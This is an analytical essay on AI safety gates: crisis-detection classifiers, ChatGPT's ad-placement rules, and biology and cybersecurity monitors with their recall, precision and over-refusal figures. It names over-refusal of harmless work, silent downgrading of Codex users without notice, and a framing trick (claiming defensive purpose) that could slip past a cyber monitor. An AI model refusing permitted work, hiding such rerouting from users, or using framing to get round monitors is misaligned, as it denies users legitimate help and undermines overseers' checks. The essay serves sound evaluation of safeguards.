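OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke its own rules. Separately, OpenAI said that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting their thresholds. Lowering a threshold can compensate for scores that are slightly too low, but it doesn't give the classifier earlier messages that it never received.

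A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that when ChatGPT's system detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to answer, but OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

The company had started testing this by late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that routing happens "on a per-message basis" and that the switch is temporary. OpenAI had said that the router takes the conversation's context into account, but the protection can still end partway through a conversation. In the teacher's conversation, a reasoning model might answer message 1 and the default model might answer the request for a recipe, so the router would have to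 recognise the danger again by message 10.

Turley was responding to what he called "strong reactions" from users. A false positive here is more disruptive than an unwanted helpline number, because it replaces the user's chosen model in the middle of a personal conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran the tests with and without "safety context", which brings together warning signs from separate conversations, and reported significant gains for Astra on every set. It chose difficult cases, so the scores do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

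The AI company Anthropic uses a separate classifier on Claude.ai, the website for its chatbot Claude. A small model scans each active conversation, and if it flags one, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained person to chat with. Anthropic has the model flag possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide. Its written protocol also includes users who ask how to help somebody else.

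The classifier therefore detects a topic as much as a situation. This works for showing a banner, which does a novelist little harm and may help a worried friend, but it would be a poor basis for alerting a relative. Neither document gives the classifier's recall or false positive rate.

In late 2025, Anthropic published results from tests of Claude's own replies without its system prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The two tests used different cases, so length may not explain the whole difference. In a third test, Opus 4.5 took over real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. It responded appropriately in 91% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

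Newer models have not always done better. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to Claude.ai's system prompt largely fixed them. The later card for Fable 5.1 reports mixed results, and Anthropic again found that safety instructions in the system prompt helped. Another company building a product on the same model would have to write such instructions itself.

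Ash combines several of these methods. Its classifier is a cascade. If the second stage confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. If the teacher's first message triggered this closer monitoring, it would probably have ended before he asked about the cats.

Figures from Stamatis and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much Ash's classifier misses. The classifier flagged 456 of the 800 conversations that a language-model judge had flagged, and clinicians confirmed that it had missed 80 sensitive conversations among the other 344. It therefore caught at most 85% of the sensitive conversations in this group, or 456 of 536 if all 456 were truly sensitive.

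A gate with several possible actions also has to distinguish degrees of danger. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots performed adequately when risk was very low or very high but failed at intermediate levels. In one study, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran described to it, regardless of severity. The models in these studies are now old, but choosing between showing a banner, switching to a different model and phoning a relative is still hardest in intermediate cases.

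### Flags that change nothing

Even a correct flag is useless if no suitable action follows. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm without intervening. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in the conversations, six times as often as he did. If these figures are right, the conversations contained ample evidence of risk and the classifier flagged it many times, so better recall would probably not have helped.

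In a public statement on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" weighed heavily on it. It said that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, and that this training can become less reliable in long conversations. The statement did not name the case or discuss the alleged flags. OpenAI has since reported that a court combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

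The August statement also shows that the consequences of a flag depended on its category. If the system detected a user planning to harm other people, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account or contact the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, and the statement describes no similar human review for them. Someone in danger of suicide therefore depended mainly on the chatbot's replies, the part of the system that OpenAI said could weaken over time.

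Continuing a flagged conversation can be acceptable. Liu and colleagues counted it as a major safety error if a chatbot abruptly ended a conversation without offering a safe alternative. But the flag should change something, such as the content of the reply or whether another person finds out.

Judging whether the response was good enough can be hard. Stamatis and colleagues counted three Ash conversations about self-harm as failures because the user received no crisis resources. In one of them, the chatbot had persuaded the user to promise to contact another person. In another, the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away. Checking consistently for a helpline number is easy, but it does not measure whether the conversation helped.

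OpenAI has since added ways to alert someone close to the user. In September 2025 it announced that it would notify parents when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional version for adults, who can name a friend or relative in advance. ChatGPT may notify that person if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

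Each step reduces the share of people an alert can protect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector catches 90% of people in serious danger, 20% of people in serious danger have named a contact, and reviewers approve 80% of correct flags. If these rates are independent, an alert goes out for 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 14%, of the people in danger. Improving the detector to 100% would raise this only to 16%, while doubling the number of people with a contact would raise it to 29%.

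In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers never received the parental alerts, and the failure could have occurred at the detector or at any later step. To find out where an alert fails, outside testers would need OpenAI's records of which messages it flagged, when reviewers saw them and when it sent a notification.

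## Advertising in ChatGPT and the promise to avoid sensitive conversations

The software that decides whether ChatGPT shows an advert has to recognise some of the same situations as the software that offers a helpline. OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that during the test adverts would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", and said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". By the end of August, the adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year and tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

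Adverts appear only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, normally in a labelled box below the answer. OpenAI's software chooses an advert partly by comparing the conversation with "context hints", in which advertisers describe the conversations they want to reach. It also has to decide whether the conversation may carry an advert at all, and the promise to avoid sensitive conversations depends on that decision.

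### From topics to personal situations

OpenAI's placement policy, last updated on 20 November 2026, has two lists of conversations in which adverts should not appear. The 19 "brand-unsafe contexts" include hate speech, graphic violence, weapons and terrorism, and overlap heavily with GARM's categories. The three "sensitive user contexts" are emotional dependence on ChatGPT, conversations about personal or mental health, and other vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing or serious financial hardship.

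The lists protect different people. An airline will pay to keep its adverts away from news of a plane crash, because the placement would embarrass it. Companies boycotted YouTube in 2017 for a similar reason, to protect their own reputations. But a lender may be glad to reach somebody who cannot pay the rent. Advertisers therefore have much less reason to demand that adverts be reliably kept away from vulnerable users than from unsafe topics, or to check that they are.

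OpenAI decides whether a conversation belongs on either list by considering its subject, whether that subject is central to the discussion, and whether somebody has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. Adverts may still appear after a passing reference to a listed subject, but calling a conversation educational or fictional does not automatically permit them. OpenAI does not specify in the policy how much weight each factor carries, and it says the examples given are not exhaustive.

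These rules are narrower than the February promise. OpenAI published its first advertising policy in March, and in April it stopped blocking adverts by default in conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out in August that the February announcement still carried the old wording, although OpenAI had updated that post three times. OpenAI's help page has a third version:

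| | Health | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| February announcement | Health and mental health | Politics |
| Help page | Personal health and mental health | Politics |
| November policy | A sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend; serious mental distress in a specific person | Advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilisation |

The February wording covers a question about how vaccines work, because the question is about health, but the other two wordings probably do not. A question about how proportional representation works is about politics but is not advocacy, so an advert beneath it would seem to break the rule on the help page but comply with the policy.

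A good argument for the April change is that a ban on the whole subject of health would keep adverts away from questions about toothpaste and running shoes, where few people would feel hurt by them. But OpenAI's promise on health now depends on the situation rather than the topic, and a situation is harder to judge from the text. The new promise also covers fewer conversations than the old one, and an outsider would find it harder to catch OpenAI breaking it.

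Emotional dependence is even harder to detect from one conversation. Someone who has stopped seeing friends and talks to ChatGPT every night may have an ordinary chat about a film. The dependence shows in how the person uses ChatGPT over weeks, so a gate that receives only the current conversation would rarely detect it.

OpenAI has revised the policy seven times since March, and several revisions concern who may advertise. In the United States it now approves some advertisers of health insurance, dental care, medical tests, credit cards and personal loans. The 10 August version still banned adverts for legal services, but OpenAI allowed them later that month for licensed American professionals.

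The rules on advertisers also limit the harm that the gate's mistakes can do. Throughout ChatGPT, OpenAI bans adverts for debt settlement, credit repair, and health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". If the gate fails to detect that a user is in debt, an advert for a debt-settlement firm still should not appear below the answer, but one for an approved personal lender could.

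### Four conversations

The tests are easiest to understand from examples. In these four invented conversations:

- A man asks which home blood-pressure monitors are the most accurate.
- A woman writes that her husband starts chemotherapy on Monday, and asks what he will be able to eat.
- A man asks for a simple budgeting app and adds that he is two months behind on the rent.
- A user asks for a short story in which a father tells his children that his cancer has come back, and then asks how long a man like that would live.

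| Conversation | Sensitive subject | Central? | Real person's situation disclosed? | Advert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure monitor | Health | Yes | No | Probably allowed |
| Chemotherapy | Cancer treatment | Yes | Yes, the husband's | Excluded |
| Budgeting app | Debt and housing | Arguable | Yes, the user's | Unclear |
| Short story | Terminal illness | Yes | Not openly | Unclear |

The man mentions his rent arrears in only half a sentence, so a reviewer could treat them as a passing reference. Another could reply that they are the reason for the whole conversation and that the policy lists both unstable housing and serious financial hardship. The widow who asked for a week of dinners is a milder case, since her husband's death explains only why she is cooking for one. The man is also easy to sell to. OpenAI may permit adverts for budgeting apps even without the approval that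 a bank needs, so a highly relevant advert could be available in a conversation where adverts may need to be blocked.

The short story is difficult for another reason. The policy's entries on health and vulnerability are about real people, and the father in the story is fictional. But if the user is writing about himself, the conversation should be treated like the one about chemotherapy. His last question suggests that he might be, though novelists ask such questions too. OpenAI's rule about fictional framing allows the gate to exclude the conversation but doesn't specify when it should.

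### Adverts on commercial prompts

The largest published count of ChatGPT adverts comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells software for tracking them. On 23 July 2026 it collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 subject areas. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, compares the results with an earlier study of AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search:

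| Prompts | With adverts in ChatGPT | With adverts in AI Mode | ChatGPT adverts off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.94% | 29.45% | 14.35% |
| Healthcare | 28.69% | 2.64% | 5% |
| News and politics | 28.76% | 6.8% | 54.2% |

SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose, so its 28.69% figure for health does not measure how often the classifier missed a sensitive conversation. Since April, OpenAI's policy has permitted adverts beside health questions that disclose nothing personal, such as the one about blood-pressure monitors. Many of the news and politics prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions rather than politics itself. As Search Engine Journal notes, SE Ranking did not publish its prompts, so nobody else can check how many of them the policy was meant to protect.

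A missing advert is equally hard to interpret. Only 12.76% of prompts about relationships produced an advert, perhaps because the gate excluded some of them, or because few companies wanted to advertise alongside them. The same prompt could also produce an advert in one session and none in the next.

The healthcare figure is still informative about the February promise. Commercial prompts about healthcare were slightly more likely than the average prompt to carry an advert, which would be strange if OpenAI still kept adverts away from health as a subject. The adverts on those prompts were also nearly always on topic, so the matching software had apparently recognised the subject of the conversation. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's rules allowed the adverts.

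Search Engine Journal has doubts about the comparison with Google because SE Ranking picked prompts to trigger text adverts in Google's system and collected the two sets of results 23 days apart. But picking prompts that way should have raised Google's rate, so it does not explain why the rate was so low for healthcare. Although AI Mode showed only 91 healthcare adverts, the category had about 2,500 prompts, so the gap is too large to be chance. Google may exclude health more broadly, as OpenAI first said it would, or it may have had fewer health advertisers in AI Mode, and the counts do not show which.

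SE Ranking separately measured whether adverts were off topic. It converted each prompt and advert into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar each advert was to its prompt. An advert counted as off topic if it was no more similar to its own prompt than adverts usually were to randomly chosen prompts. One prompt about subscribing to the Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, brought up an advert for a Texan electricity company. The leading advertiser in news and politics was a direct-mail company, probably because the software connected newspaper subscriptions with post.

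Such mistakes waste the advertiser's money but don't break OpenAI's promise to users. An advert for a funeral plan beneath a conversation about a dying parent would be on topic but much worse, because it would break that promise. The 14.35% figure therefore measures how well OpenAI matches adverts to subjects, not the error rate of the gate. It suggests that in July the system could still misinterpret a short, simple request.

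SE Ranking also ran its own adverts, which appeared more than 97,000 times over about two weeks. Deda reports that advertisers cannot see the conversations in which their adverts appeared. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents advertisers from searching their own records for bad placements, as the marketers in the Adalytics case did. Only the user and OpenAI can see the advert and the conversation together.

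### An audit with simulated accounts

On 5 August 2026 Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an academic audit using 91 accounts that imitated users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers. That is fewer than three adverts per 100 conversations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for requests about products, between 10% and 14% of sessions had adverts.

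The main finding was that accounts associated with higher median household incomes were less likely to see adverts. For every additional $1,000, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, the factor is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the richer account would have had little more than a third of the poorer one's odds. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not explain the income pattern and did not attribute it to deliberate targeting by OpenAI.

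The pattern matters for the promise because people with little money are more likely to be in the financial trouble that the policy lists. If poorer users see more adverts in general, and the classifier misses the same share of sensitive conversations for everyone, poorer users will also see more adverts in conversations that should have none.

Communicate Online's account includes results on income, race, advertisers and the appearance of the adverts, but none on sensitive conversations. The audit's method could be adapted to test them. Counting the adverts in a few hundred sad conversations would not be enough, because most conversations have no advert anyway. Suppose 300 conversations about bereavement produced none. By the rule of three, the true rate of adverts could still be 1%. If adverts appear in 2.8% of comparable harmless conversations, the gate could be missing 36% of bereaved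 users (1 ÷ 2.8).

Pairs of conversations would work better. Auditors could ask for a budgeting app in one conversation, and in its twin ask the same thing while disclosing serious debt. If a is the share of plain versions with an advert and m is the gate's miss rate, an advert should appear in a share a × m of the versions with the disclosure. The miss rate is therefore:

m = rate with the disclosure ÷ rate without it

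If adverts appeared in a hypothetical 25% of the plain conversations and 2% of those with a sensitive disclosure, the miss rate would be 8%. This assumes that the disclosure affects only the gate's decision. That may be wrong, since mentioning debt could attract lenders or put off the makers of budgeting apps. Auditors would therefore want to test many subjects. They would also have to write disclosures as indirect as those of real users, or they would measure only the easy cases.

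Such a test has to run on the product that people use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical shopping questions, a fraction of a second apart, to the ChatGPT website and to the version that OpenAI sells to developers. On average, only 12% of the websites that either version displayed as sources appeared in both. They studied recommendations, not adverts, but the result suggests that auditing the developer version, though more convenient, may not show what people see on the website.

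### Questions from the critics

Several critics had questioned the promise before any data was available. On 22 January 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how the company would keep adverts out of conversations about health, mental health or politics (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He also asked whether OpenAI would use information from those conversations to choose adverts in later chats. If it did, someone who had talked through a crisis with ChatGPT might later see an advert based on that conversation.

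The placement gate does not protect against this. It could correctly withhold every advert on the night of the crisis and allow one beneath a recipe the next day, even if the software had chosen that advert because of the crisis. According to OpenAI's help page, past chats and memories can influence which advert appears if personalisation is on. OpenAI also promises there that advertisers never receive users' chats or sensitive information. But its software could use a sensitive chat to choose an advert without sharing the chat with the advertiser, and the page does not specify whether this is allowed. Users can switch personalisation off, or use a temporary chat, which shows no adverts.

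*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the more basic question of how a language model can tell what is sensitive among the billions of very personal questions that people ask. In the tests on distress, models usually recognised a problem when the user stated it plainly, but some did much worse when the signs were scattered. However, false positives matter less for an advertising gate than for a crisis alert, because nobody comes to harm if a user in good health sees no advert. OpenAI could therefore set a low threshold and accept many false positives.

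Whether it would do so depends on incentives, because OpenAI loses the revenue from every advert it withholds. The University of Sydney article asked whether voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to the business. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI relaxed the rule on medical, legal and financial advice within about two months of the launch and has since admitted more kinds of advertiser, but the current policy protects some people whom the February wording did not mention, such as a user who is lonely or about to lose a home. The April change may have been a sensible correction of a rule that excluded too much, but this is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless conversations the old rule excluded and how many sensitive ones the new rule allows adverts in.

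### The figure that would test the promise

To catch mistakes, OpenAI says it uses language models and other classifiers to review each advert and its landing page before the advert runs. People review some decisions, depending on how severe or uncertain the case is. Afterwards, the company monitors user reports, automated metrics and "ongoing quality evaluations". OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that "no review system is perfect". When it confirms a problem, it may pause the advert while it investigates, and it uses what it learns to improve detection.

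Most of this procedure is designed for bad adverts. In the conversation about chemotherapy, an advert for a meal kit might be honest, legal and well made, and wrong only because of where it appeared. Pausing it would let another advert take its place, because the fault is in the check that allowed adverts into the conversation. User reports are also a weak signal of this fault. OpenAI invites people to report adverts that are misleading, unsafe or inappropriate or that violate its policies, but a woman worried about her husband is unlikely to know that the placement policy exists.

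In March OpenAI reported that adverts had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. It gave no numbers, and showing adverts in a few sensitive conversations would hardly change such averages anyway. If one advert in 1,000 ran in a sensitive conversation and all of those users dismissed it, the overall dismissal rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points.

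The gate's miss rate would test the promise. This is the share of conversations the gate lets through out of all those that people applying the policy would judge unsuitable for adverts. OpenAI might prefer to publish the share of adverts that ran in suitable conversations, but that figure would reveal very little. Suppose that 20,000 of a million conversations are sensitive and that adverts appear in 10% of the conversations the gate allows. Without a gate, 2,000 of the 100,000 adverts would run in sensitive conversations, and OpenAI could truthfully report that 98% were well placed. With a gate that missed 5% of sensitive conversations, the figure would rise only to 99.9%, even though the gate would prevent 1,900 of the 2,000 bad placements.

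Measuring the miss rate should be easier here than for suicide risk, because illness, grief and money troubles are more common. If 2% of conversations were sensitive, as in this example, reviewers would find about 300 of them by reading 15,000 conversations at random. At a base rate of 0.05%, they would have to read 600,000. This would intrude on people's privacy, but OpenAI could ask users to volunteer their conversations, or remove names and other identifying details first. It would also need to publish the reviewers' instructions, since the measured miss rate depends on how they classify conversations like that of the man with the rent arrears.

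OpenAI has not given a miss rate in its policy, help page or updates on the advertising test, but European regulation may provide another way to obtain one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which brings independent audits and access to data for researchers. An auditor with OpenAI's records could check the gate's decision in every sampled conversation, including those in which no advertiser wanted to place an ad.

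## Topic gates for biology and cybersecurity requests

When an advertising gate wrongly flags a harmless conversation, OpenAI loses the income from one advert. A false alarm from a biology or cybersecurity gate can cut off an answer to a scientist or interrupt a programmer's work, and a miss could help somebody make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Under the Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for such dangers, OpenAI adds safeguards to any model it rates "High" or "Critical" in either subject. These safeguards include a gate that first checks the topic.

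### From topic to threat

OpenAI first used a two-stage monitor for biology in 2025, on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. It copied the design for cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, in February 2026. OpenAI describes the steps in that model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a release.

Two models screen each text in a cascade. A small, fast classifier first decides whether the text is related to a subject such as biology. A request for a pasta recipe isn't, so it doesn't reach the second model. The classifier passes on both a student's question about cell division and a request for help with a dangerous virus, because both are about biology. A slower reasoning model then compares the text with a written list of threats and decides which entry it matches, if any. If the entry is serious enough, the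 system blocks the response.

The list for cybersecurity has three main levels. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Level | What it covers | OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could help an attacker if misused | Allowed |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, large-scale scanning, automated searches for security flaws | Monitored; frequent users must verify their identity |
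| Harmful actions | Malware, stolen passwords or data, damage to other people's systems | Forbidden |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another kind of detector for the two larger models in that family. "Activation classifiers" monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If these match a pattern associated with harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI also uses activations to detect the topic. The older topic classifier still runs alongside this detector, and a flag from either one sends the text to the reasoning model. OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September.

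### What the published error rates mean

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold so that it caught at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample resembling real traffic. Many of the misses may have been texts that barely touched on the subject, such as a billing question that mentioned a password, so the 90% figure does not measure the share of attacks caught. OpenAI did not report the classifier's precision, but a false positive at this stage only uses some extra computing unless the reasoning model also makes a mistake.

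The reasoning model's errors matter more, because its decision can block an answer. On a test labelled by cybersecurity experts, it scored as follows:

| Text judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's response | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The classifier wrongly flagged about three responses for every one it flagged correctly. The test was deliberately hard, with dangerous texts that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between the two dual-use levels. In ordinary traffic, harmless texts would be easier to recognise but dangerous ones would be much rarer, so precision could be higher or lower than in the test.

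OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible. But it also lists low precision among the remaining security risks, because false positives fill the queue for automated and human review and can delay the discovery of a real attacker. Lowering the threshold further could therefore make the system slower to stop real attackers.

The GPT-5.6 card gives recall for the two stages together, which avoids having to multiply figures from different tests:

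| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Responses | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

"Overall" presumably counts a case as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the response. If so, checking both helps a good deal in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity. If errors on prompts and responses were independent, overall recall for cybersecurity would be 1 − 0.251 × 0.202, or about 95%. The actual figure is less than one percentage point above the recall for responses alone, so the system also missed the prompt in nearly every case where it missed the response. Checking the same exchange again with the same kind of judge adds little if the judge fails to recognize what is dangerous about it.

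OpenAI again chose difficult cases for this test, and it doesn't report the precision. It says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship, block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those on earlier models, and that this can cause friction for harmless users. Without the precision, people outside the company can't tell how much of the extra blocking was useful.

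An outside test of biology safeguards measured both kinds of error. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio sent GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra requests that it thought a model should refuse, along with harmless ones. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group and Sol refused 66.2%, but Astra allowed only 95.3% of the harmless requests, while Sol allowed 99%. These results are for the whole product, because a refusal by the model counts the same as a block by the monitor.

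If one in 1,000 biology requests deserves refusal, then out of 100,000 requests Astra would correctly refuse about 17 more than Sol and wrongly refuse about 3,700 more. Under the rule for setting thresholds, the change is worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than about 220 false refusals. That seems easy to accept when a miss means helping with a biological weapon, but not when the request merely sounds advanced. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers a model fails to refuse can vary widely in risk.

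All these figures come from tests that people have already devised. Skilled testers keep finding ways past the safeguards, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in every round of its cybersecurity testing of GPT-5.6.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a gate that Anthropic built from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with, mainly concerning chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A language model turned the list into a large number of training examples for the classifiers. The harmless entries matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on the forbidden ones might flag a recipe for mustard after learning to block recipes for mustard gas.

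One classifier checked the user's input, and another scored the model's output during generation so that the system could stop an answer partway through. On real traffic, the pair raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Both increases are substantial for a company that handles millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

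In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues switched to a cascade. A detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activations on every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which judges the answer together with the question that led to it. The refusal rate on real traffic fell to 0.05%, and the added compute fell to about 1%. OpenAI's activation classifiers, introduced in July 2026, use a similar idea. Because the model has already done most of the processing needed to understand the text, a small program can reuse the results.

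A refusal rate of 0.05% is very low, but it still means 500 refusals per million requests. Serious attempts to make a weapon are very rare, so nearly all of those refusals are probably mistakes, and what happens after a request is flagged matters a great deal.

In September 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 4.5 users switch to the older Sonnet 4, which it considered less risky, to continue a conversation that classifiers had interrupted. It said then that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers. Anthropic relied less on classifiers alone for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more dangerous model. *Section 3*, an outside summary of that model's system card, reports that similar detectors monitored three categories of cybersecurity use and that only vetted partners had access to the model.

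### Which harmless work gets flagged

A false positive rate doesn't show who is affected. Anthropic found some false positives with Clio, a tool that uses a language model to summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group, so staff can look for patterns without reading individual chats. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues compared these groups with the flags from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Some groups attracted many flags although their conversations were harmless.

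The classifiers wrongly flagged some requests for advice on the user's own résumé, apparently because a résumé is full of personal information. They also sometimes misclassified programming questions about security, networking or collecting data from websites as hacking attempts, and flagged some questions about Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics as violent.

Those classifiers are now old, but users made very similar complaints after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for programmers who use OpenAI's coding tool Codex, lists work that users say has triggered the tool's cybersecurity monitor. The list includes writing login code, handling cookies, interpreting network traffic, and collecting data from websites. One user reported being flagged while tidying up a user interface, and another while speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition.

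Vaughan's explanations, such as that the login code resembles an attempt to steal passwords, are partly guesswork because OpenAI does not publish the reasons for individual flags. Users may also not know which message in a long session triggered the flag. But two companies' classifiers, more than a year apart, seem to have had trouble with much the same kinds of programming. This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the work itself, since code that protects passwords also has to handle them.

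### When Codex quietly changed models

OpenAI sent some GPT-5.3-Codex requests flagged as high-risk to a less capable model instead of refusing them. This can be a sensible compromise because harmless users still get an answer while attackers get weaker help, but it worked badly in the first weeks.

On 12 February 2026, a subscriber to OpenAI's most expensive plan noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and saw that GPT-5.2, an older model, was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the problem came back even though the subscriber had already verified their identity on OpenAI's page for cybersecurity users. This is one person's account, but the model's name appears in the log.

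Part of the cause seems to have been a bug that wrongly flagged users for cyber abuse. OpenAI reportedly fixed it without requiring users to do anything. OpenAI was also still adjusting the classifier, as it acknowledged at the time. The number of people affected is unclear. Vaughan mentions dozens of reports on the project's public issue tracker, but these must be a small part of the total, since most people who get worse code from an AI model do not check which model wrote it.

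The main objection to rerouting without a notice is that the developer receives fewer reports of false positives and may conclude that the classifier is more precise than it is. A refusal annoys users, but they can see it and complain, and the developer can count the complaints. An unannounced change of model just looks like the product is performing worse than usual. A company might accept this drawback to hide its monitor from attackers, but attackers can read the logs too.

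OpenAI responded with a notice, quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its forum, telling users that they could regain access by verifying their identity and promising notifications in every version of Codex. In March, in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI announced that it no longer downgraded the model for cybersecurity use. It had developed a way to block individual messages, which it used for customers who had arranged for OpenAI not to keep their data. For other customers, it relied more on monitoring because it could investigate their accounts afterwards.

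The change may not have reached everyone. At the end of April, Vaughan, citing OpenAI's documentation, wrote that requests were still being rerouted to GPT-5.2, even for users of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Either the documentation was out of date or the practice had survived in Codex under some conditions. By July, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI was letting users in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The technical result is much like the February version, but the user knows about the switch and chooses it.

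### The same words from two people

Vaughan advises programmers to avoid false flags by explaining their purpose. They should ask Codex to review the auth module for weaknesses so that they can fix them before release, instead of asking it to "find vulnerabilities in the auth module". They can also add a standing note to the project saying that all its security code is for defence.

This advice is reasonable for an honest programmer and may well help, but an attacker could type the same note. If the classifier accepts the note, it also lets the attacker through. If it ignores the note, the honest programmer has no way to explain the request. Reading the text more accurately cannot solve this, because both people can submit identical text.

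Suppose 1,000 people paste in the same code and ask for a working demonstration that its flaw is real. Of these, 990 are defenders, who need the demonstration to convince a colleague that a repair is urgent, and ten are attackers. Blocking the request turns away all 990 defenders, for a precision of 1%, while allowing it helps the ten attackers. A better detector would not change these numbers, because it would receive the same input from all 1,000 people.

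A gate that decides by topic alone would do even worse. It would have to treat this request like a student's question about how encryption works, since both are about cybersecurity. It could either block the whole subject, including nearly all the harmless work in it, or allow everything, including the dangerous requests. OpenAI's second stage improves on this by checking what the user wants done, to whose system and on what scale. For example, scanning thousands of strangers' servers is more suspicious than checking one file, regardless of who makes the request.

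The details of the task can narrow the gap further. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI consulted a council of cybersecurity advisers about legitimate work that its safeguards might obstruct. The advisers recommended leaving much vulnerability research open to everyone if it concerned the user's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory set-up, and produced something a defender needs, such as a tested repair. A model can often identify open-source code, but it usually cannot verify that a system belongs to the user, and attackers have an incentive to claim ownership.

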